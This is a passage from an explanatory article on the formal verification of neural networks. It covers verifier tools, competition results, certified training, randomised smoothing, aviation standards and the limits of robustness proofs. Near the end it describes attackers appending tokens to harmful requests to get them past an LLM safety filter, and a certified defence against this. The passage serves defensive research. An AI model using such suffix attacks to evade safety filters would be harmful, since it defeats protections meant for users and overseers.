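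A graphics processor can do this for many branches at once, because each branch needs the same calculation with different numbers. Simplex solvers are much harder to run in parallel. For networks with harder queries, α,β-CROWN also adds *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that remove part of the relaxation without removing any of the network's real behaviour. For smaller networks, it can still fall back on the mixed-integer encoding, using its own tight bounds for $l$ and $u$.

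König compared five verifiers that run on CPUs with three that run on GPUs. The queries tested robustness within an L∞ distance of 0.012 (about three grey levels) of each of 100 images per network. On 25 ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, the CPU tools together solved 972 of 2,500 queries and the GPU tools 2,364. On 25 ReLU networks for MNIST, the totals were 1,913 and 2,308. Part of this difference comes from the GPU hardware, which also costs more to run.

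Of the 2,364 answers on CIFAR-10, 2,262 were SAT and only 102 were proofs, because most of the networks were not robust around those photographs. On MNIST, most of the answers were proofs, 2,180 in all. A count of solved queries is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless it separates SAT answers from proofs.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Reluplex's SMT approach has continued in Marabou, which König lists as superseding Reluplex. Marabou keeps the simplex core and the lazy treatment of ReLUs, but it deduces more about which activation states are possible and also accepts sigmoid and max-pooling nodes. It was one of the five CPU-based tools in that comparison, but it is not among the tools ranked in the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

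NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is closer to the current leaders. Like other SMT solvers, it combines a SAT solver with a theory solver, but its theory solver calculates bounds on the network's outputs instead of running simplex as Reluplex does. In the two-input example at $\delta = 0.45$, the SAT solver might first assume that the first ReLU is active. The theory solver then calculates that the margin is at least 0.1, which contradicts the query, so NeuralSAT records that this ReLU cannot be active in a counterexample. If the ReLU is inactive, the margin is at least 1, which also contradicts the query, so NeuralSAT returns UNSAT.

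Recording conflicts in this way is the conflict-driven clause learning described earlier. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning for particular networks, which is useful because many verifiers have dozens of settings.

### The competition results

The annual VNN-COMP is the main public comparison of these tools. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Within each set of queries, called a benchmark, the organisers scale the tools' totals so that the best is 100. This keeps benchmarks with many queries from dominating the overall score.

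The penalty for one wrong answer can outweigh several correct answers. In 2026 the verifier nnenum answered 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries correctly and one wrongly. It received 1,680 points, fewer than another tool, Bright, which answered only 179 correctly but none wrongly.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first in the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN won again in Lisbon in July 2026, with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT moved ahead of NeuralSAT, with 1,813.6 points to 1,725.5. NeuralSAT solved nearly as many queries as PyRAT, but the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

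Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the techniques above, including slope optimization, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It had no incorrect answers in the main track.

The main track had 3,373 queries, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. This average hides large differences between benchmarks. The table gives the share solved by three tools, with 2025 results for the last three rows:

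| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (2026) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Image generators (2026) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (2026) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier (2025) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
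| Vision transformers (2025) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| VGG16 (2025) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% | – | 77.8% |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Each query had a time limit of 100 seconds on these two collections and on the vision transformers, and 116 seconds on ACAS Xu, where Reluplex had taken 50 hours for one proof. The newer tools also ran on much faster hardware, so the difference in time is not due to the algorithms alone.

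ACAS Xu also shows how much splitting contributes. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN with fixed slopes, then CROWN with optimized slopes, but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The image benchmarks are harder than a random selection of images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer queries, and left out images that a basic form of CROWN could already prove robust. The shares in the table therefore understate how many ordinary test images the tools could settle. A benchmark designed by one tool's developers may also favour that tool's approach, although any participant could propose a benchmark.

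Comparing results from different years is also risky. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's result rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2026. But NeuralSAT's rose from 56% to 68.5%, even though both years' reports list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, some of the improvement came from easier queries rather than better tools.

The tool that claims to solve the highest share of queries does not always have the best result, because some of its answers may be wrong. In 2025, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflicted with those counterexamples. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong.

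### Why the number of parameters is misleading

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 queries and only 62.5% of the transformer queries. The two benchmarks require verifying very different things, so these results don't mean that large networks are easier to verify.

Some VGG16 queries allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, most values in the network's early layers stay fixed and many others can change only slightly, however many weights the network has. In the transformer queries, all 3,072 inputs can change by up to 1/255. Transformers also multiply values computed from the input together and apply softmax functions, so a verifier needs relaxations for these operations as well as for ReLUs. The benchmark's designers made these transformers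 unusually shallow, with two or three layers, to keep verification feasible, and removed every image for which an attack succeeded or a basic proof was easy.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard the image generators in the table are to verify. They have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes. Unlike a classifier, each network produces a picture of a vehicle at a given distance and then estimates that distance from the picture. The query bounds the error in that estimate.

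With many inputs, the number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the total number. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does so by making decided ReLUs undecided. A simple identity shows how such a change can work. If an active ReLU returns a value $z$ between 1 and 3, we can write

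$$z = 2 + \max(0,\, z - 2) - \max(0,\, 2 - z).$$

The right-hand side has two ReLUs, and both switch state at $z = 2$. The output is unchanged for every $z$ in the range, but relaxing each ReLU to a triangle now allows a result as high as 2.5 at $z = 2$. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the queries in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original networks, including some ACAS Xu networks, with rewritten ones.

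The same caution applies to results for language classifiers. In the safeNLP benchmark, the task is, for example, to detect whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies 30 numbers derived from the sentence. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. These results cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs, and some rewordings of a sentence may fall outside the verified box.

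Exact verification of image classifiers when every pixel can change slightly is therefore currently routine only up to about a few million parameters, and even at that size many hard queries time out. The VGG16 results show that some queries can be verified on a much larger network. No complete verifier could have done this when Huang and colleagues searched VGG16 in 2016.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

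A developer who wants proofs can also change the network, because two networks can be equally robust at a point and still differ greatly in how hard this is to prove. For example, the classifier with scores $A = 1$ and $B = \max(0, 2x_2)$ has the same label and the same robust radius, 0.5, at $(0.5, 0)$ as the two-input network above. But its $B$ is at most $2\delta$ in the box, so plain intervals give the exact margin of $1 - 2\delta$ and prove robustness up to the radius.

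*Certified training* is meant to produce networks that are easier to verify. In its simplest form, the training program computes interval bounds on the scores over the whole perturbation region of each training image, then adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin. This tends to produce robust networks with tight bounds, but it restricts the weights so much that accuracy falls. Many current methods combine this with adversarial training, which adjusts the weights only against the attacks tried during training. MTL-IBP, for example, uses a weighted average of the two errors. Putting less weight on the interval-bound error usually improves accuracy on unaltered images but makes robustness harder to prove.

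*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives current figures for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and δ | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
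| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Verified accuracy also requires a proof that the label holds throughout the box. Ordinary classifiers, which use other architectures and have no such guarantee, have long exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network trained for proofs at 2/255 is roughly ten percentage points less accurate than that. One trained for 8/255 mislabels over two fifths of the unaltered images and is provably robust on only about a third of all the images.

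Queries at δ = 8/255 timed out 1.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% or 14.3% at δ = 2/255, even though the larger box is four times as wide in every direction and would normally be much harder to verify for a fixed network. The most likely reason is that training for the larger region produced networks with tighter bounds.

A timeout also makes the verified accuracy an underestimate. At 2/255, the wide network has a verified accuracy of 60.28%, lower than the standard network's 66.04%. If every query that timed out were robust, the figures would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not establish whether it is.

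Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time in total. The 2026 competition used 60 queries from these networks and deliberately included many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of the 60, Vibecheck 55%, NeuralSAT 33.3% and PyRAT 26.7%.

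## What does a proof at one input say about a classifier in use?

A proof of pointwise robustness shows that a classifier gives the same label throughout one region around one input, but the people who deploy it want to know whether it will be right on untested inputs. To conclude from the proof that it will be, they need further assumptions about the label, the new inputs and the perturbation region, and any of these assumptions can be false while the proof remains valid.

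### Robust but wrong

A classifier that answers "7" to every image is pointwise robust at every input, with an infinite robust radius, but it is wrong on about 90% of handwritten digits. Verified accuracy accounts for these errors because it is the share of all test images that are both classified correctly and proved robust, so the constant classifier scores about 10%.

A developer could run a verifier on each new input, but the correct label would be unknown. The verifier would show whether a small change to the input alters the classifier's label, which helps to flag inputs close to a decision boundary. It would not catch a mistake far from any boundary. The test for an unchanging output in the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires information about the expected answer, which has to come from the developer or another source such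 as a simulation.

### From tested inputs to new ones

A new input will almost never fall inside a region that someone has already verified. On digit images with 784 pixels valued from 0 to 1, a box with $\delta = 0.1$ covers at most $0.2^{784}$ of the possible images, or about $10^{-548}$, though this figure exaggerates the problem because most possible images look like random noise. Even among real digits, two people's handwritten 3s usually differ by nearly the full pixel range somewhere along the strokes, so a proof for one does not cover the other. ISO/IEC lists this as a drawback of local robustness properties.

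What does carry over is a frequency. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, and 900 are both correctly labelled and proven robust. The usual 95% confidence interval for the verified accuracy on all inputs of that kind is

$$0.9 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.9 \pm 0.019,$$

or 88.1% to 91.9%. Each of the 900 proofs is exact, but the average is an estimate from a sample. A better verifier does not remove this sampling error, and halving the interval takes four times as many inputs.

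The other 100 inputs may include robust ones on which the verifier timed out. The interval is also valid only if the developer didn't use these inputs to choose the network or δ. Picking the best of twenty networks on the same 1,000 inputs would favour one that scored well by chance.

The formula fails when every proof succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. A better calculation finds the highest failure rate $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 random inputs. Solving $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.003$, so a perfect result on 1,000 inputs is compatible with three failures per thousand. Showing in the same way that the rate is at most one per million would take about three million proofs, all successful. At 100 seconds each, they would take nine and a half years on one machine, or less if run in parallel on many.

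All this holds only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A draft companion standard on statistical methods, 24029-3, by ISO/IEC (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80% are male. Suppose that a classifier of spoken commands has a verified accuracy of 82% on men's voices and 98% on women's. The balanced test set gives 90%, but in use the figure is

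$$0.8 \times 82\% + 0.2 \times 98\% = 85.2\%,$$

which is well outside the interval above. Neither the network nor any of the proofs has changed. The draft therefore requires developers to collect data regularly during operation and repeat the assessment against the original thresholds.

An attacker who can choose the starting image, and not just the change to it, will deliberately violate the assumption by picking an image from the unproven tenth.

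### Changes that a small region misses

Moving a digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change how a person reads it, but at the edge of a sharp white stroke it changes some pixels from 0 to 1. That is an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible, so no useful L∞ box around the original image contains the shifted one. Small rotations, rain on a lens and a change of camera have the same effect, and so can rewording when the input is a sentence.

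A verifier can handle some of these changes by treating the change itself as the unknown. If the light dims or brightens so that every pixel is multiplied by the same factor $a$, the pixels are linear functions of $a$. The query then has one free input however many pixels the image has, and a ReLU verifier can settle it exactly. In the two-input network used throughout, with scores $A = 1 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $B = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, scaling the input $(0.5, 0)$ by $a$ gives

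$$A - B = 1 + 0.5a - 0.5a = 1$$

for every $a \ge 0$. The label therefore survives any such change, including $a = 10$, which moves the input to $(5, 0)$, nine times as far away as the L∞ robust radius of 0.5. But the proof covers only a single line of inputs and doesn't rule out adversarial examples beside it.

Rotations are harder because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, and the weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. ISO/IEC's example of a local property is that every rotation of a car image by up to 5 degrees should still get the label "car". Singh, Gehr and colleagues verified rotations in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) by dividing the range of angles into narrow slices. For each slice, they calculated bounds on every pixel and then verified the resulting box. The boxes also contain many images that are not rotations, which may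 cause false alarms unless the slices are narrow. Dividing the angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift into 100 slices each produces a million boxes to check.

No exact formula describes how fog or snow changes an image. A verifier can prove that a classifier is robust to a mathematical model of fog, but someone still has to show that the model matches real fog.

### Labels that change inside a large region

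If δ is too large, the region may contain images whose correct label has changed. With pixels from 0 to 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, the region around every image contains the image in which all pixels equal 0.5, so no classifier can be robust at two images that it labels differently. At $\delta = 0.4$, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which may be enough to turn one digit into another.

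How often people accept the new digit was the subject of an experiment by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for *invariance-based* examples: small changes that alter the label people give but not the one the classifier gives. Their program took an MNIST image, shifted and rotated images of other digits to line up with it, and used the closest match to guide the change. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

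| Largest change per pixel | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers tested a network with a verified accuracy of 87% at $\delta = 0.4$ on the images made with that distance. On the 100 images made by the program, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. These rates almost exactly match the shares of images on which the changes had failed, since the changes had succeeded on 37% and 88%. The classifier disagreed with people because it kept its original label, as the proof guaranteed.

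Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but they rightly object to reading it as 87% accuracy under attack. But the hand-made images are a deliberately bad case, so 12% isn't an estimate of how the network would do on ordinary input.

Training for robustness also made networks more prone to this failure. When a change of size 0.3 altered the human label, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that distance never did. The comparison used few images, but the same pattern appeared across networks trained for different distances, including some below 0.1. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

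A better distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image with the same label as the original closer to it than any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself.

Proofs over small regions are still useful despite these results. At $\delta = 2/255$ a person can hardly see the change to a photograph, so the original label almost certainly still applies, and networks are known to fail on changes of this kind. A proof rules out all such failures around the input, including any that a future attack might have found. Verification also leaves the network unchanged, so it can't cause the side effects of robust training. The proof does not cover rotations, weather or unusual inputs,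 which the user has to deal with separately.

### Attacks, exact proofs and randomised smoothing

Attacks can give only an upper limit on the robust radius, so Huang and colleagues consider them unsuitable as direct evidence for certification. An exact verifier can bound the radius from both sides. *Randomised smoothing* gives a lower limit that holds with high probability for a modified classifier.

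*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept the correct label on 74% of test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with $\delta = 8/255$. The best verified accuracy at the same $\delta$ among the certified networks described earlier was 35.49%. The gap does not measure how many adversarial examples AutoAttack missed, because these are different networks and the second was trained to be easy to verify. The first network's true robust accuracy is at most 74%, and the attacks can't show how much lower it might be.

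Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their network. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, because some no longer fit their original labels. If that small study is representative, even this commonly used δ is slightly too large for CIFAR-10.

Randomised smoothing works on networks too large for an exact verifier because it never looks inside them. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the most common label has probability at least $p > 0.5$, it stays the most common for every input within an L2 distance of

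$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The reason is that moving the input by a distance $r$ can lower the label's probability at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the radius is about 0.5, because moving one standard deviation lowers 84% to 50%.

The true $p$ is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, then $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about $3.8\sigma$. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the sample gave a limit above the true $p$, not the share of inputs in the region that are adversarial.

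Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, placed an image-denoising model in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at an L2 distance of 0.5. This is far beyond what exact verifiers can do on such networks when every pixel may change. But the certified region is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, an L2 change of 0.5 moves each value by about a third of a grey level. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for each answer, so a developer who deploys the original network to save time has no guarantee.

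Some verifiers now offer both kinds of evidence. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV includes a method based on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique for calibrating predictions on sampled data. This method handles larger networks and inputs than NNV's exact analysis but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Use in standards and aviation

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 24029-2 is still current, according to its listing in the British standards catalogue. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods but does not set a δ or a verified accuracy that a network must reach. A developer who claims stability has to define the domain of inputs, the allowed outputs and the property. The claim must hold throughout that domain, not just on a set of examples. Comparing two networks requires the same task, domain and objective, so "95% verified" at 1/255 can't be compared with "60%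 verified" at 8/255.

The draft of 24029-3, which is out for comment and may still change, treats statistical methods as a complement. It says they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples, but it does not call them sound. ISO/IEC also recommends reassessing a network when deployment changes its arithmetic or software, one of the causes of wrong verdicts discussed earlier.

Regulators have examined such proofs most closely in aviation. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on the ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) project. The test case was a deep network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Its output is a number used to plan maintenance on the ground, so an error would not immediately affect a flight. The project used formal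 methods and supporting statistics to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

Verifying requirements over all possible inputs took too much computation for this network, so local properties were verified at points from the test data instead. Even this showcase for formal methods therefore leaves a gap between tested and new inputs. EASA concluded that such methods can help meet several of its certification objectives, but that their scalability needs further research. The report recommends no particular tool. The verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe has since included a benchmark based on bearing-life networks.

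Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who verify networks for aircraft maintenance, read EASA's guidance as advocating formal methods as a means of compliance, a weaker position than requiring them or accepting a robustness proof as sufficient. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. Robustness testing is one item on its list, along with defined requirements, data management, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

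Regulators are still developing binding rules. In late 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

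Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the committee's slides gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

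### Language models

Pointwise robustness is hard even to define for a language model that writes free text. The output isn't drawn from a fixed list of labels, so the definition has to specify when two outputs count as the same answer. The input region is also hard to define. If each word of a 20-word request can be kept or replaced with one of nine alternatives, there are $10^{20}$ versions, and some of them will mean something different from the original. Exact verifiers also still time out on many queries about transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

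Researchers have therefore proved narrower properties of components around the model. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe. An attacker tries to get a harmful request past the filter by adding up to $d$ *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to the end. Their method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method rejects the request. One of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so if the filter labels that one harmful, the method rejects the request whichever tokens the attacker added, up to the limit of $d$.

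This guarantee is exact and doesn't depend on the size of the filter, but it has the same limits as a proof about an image. It applies only to harmful requests that the filter already recognises, and developers can only estimate from a sample how often it recognises them. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. Checking more versions of a request also gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless one by mistake.

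Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether formal proofs could cover what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantees can vary in strength, and some may be probabilistic. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that a proof is about symbols, not the world itself, and that nobody is likely to have complete enough models of domains such as human biology in the near future.

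The experience with classifiers supports part of Dickson's objection. The proof about the digit network at $\delta = 0.4$ was correct, but the formal region did not match what people meant by a harmless change. The world model and specification in the larger proposal leave much more room for such a mismatch. This experience does not show that the proposal must fail in restricted settings. For ACAS Xu, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and engineers could write down useful requirements and prove many of them.
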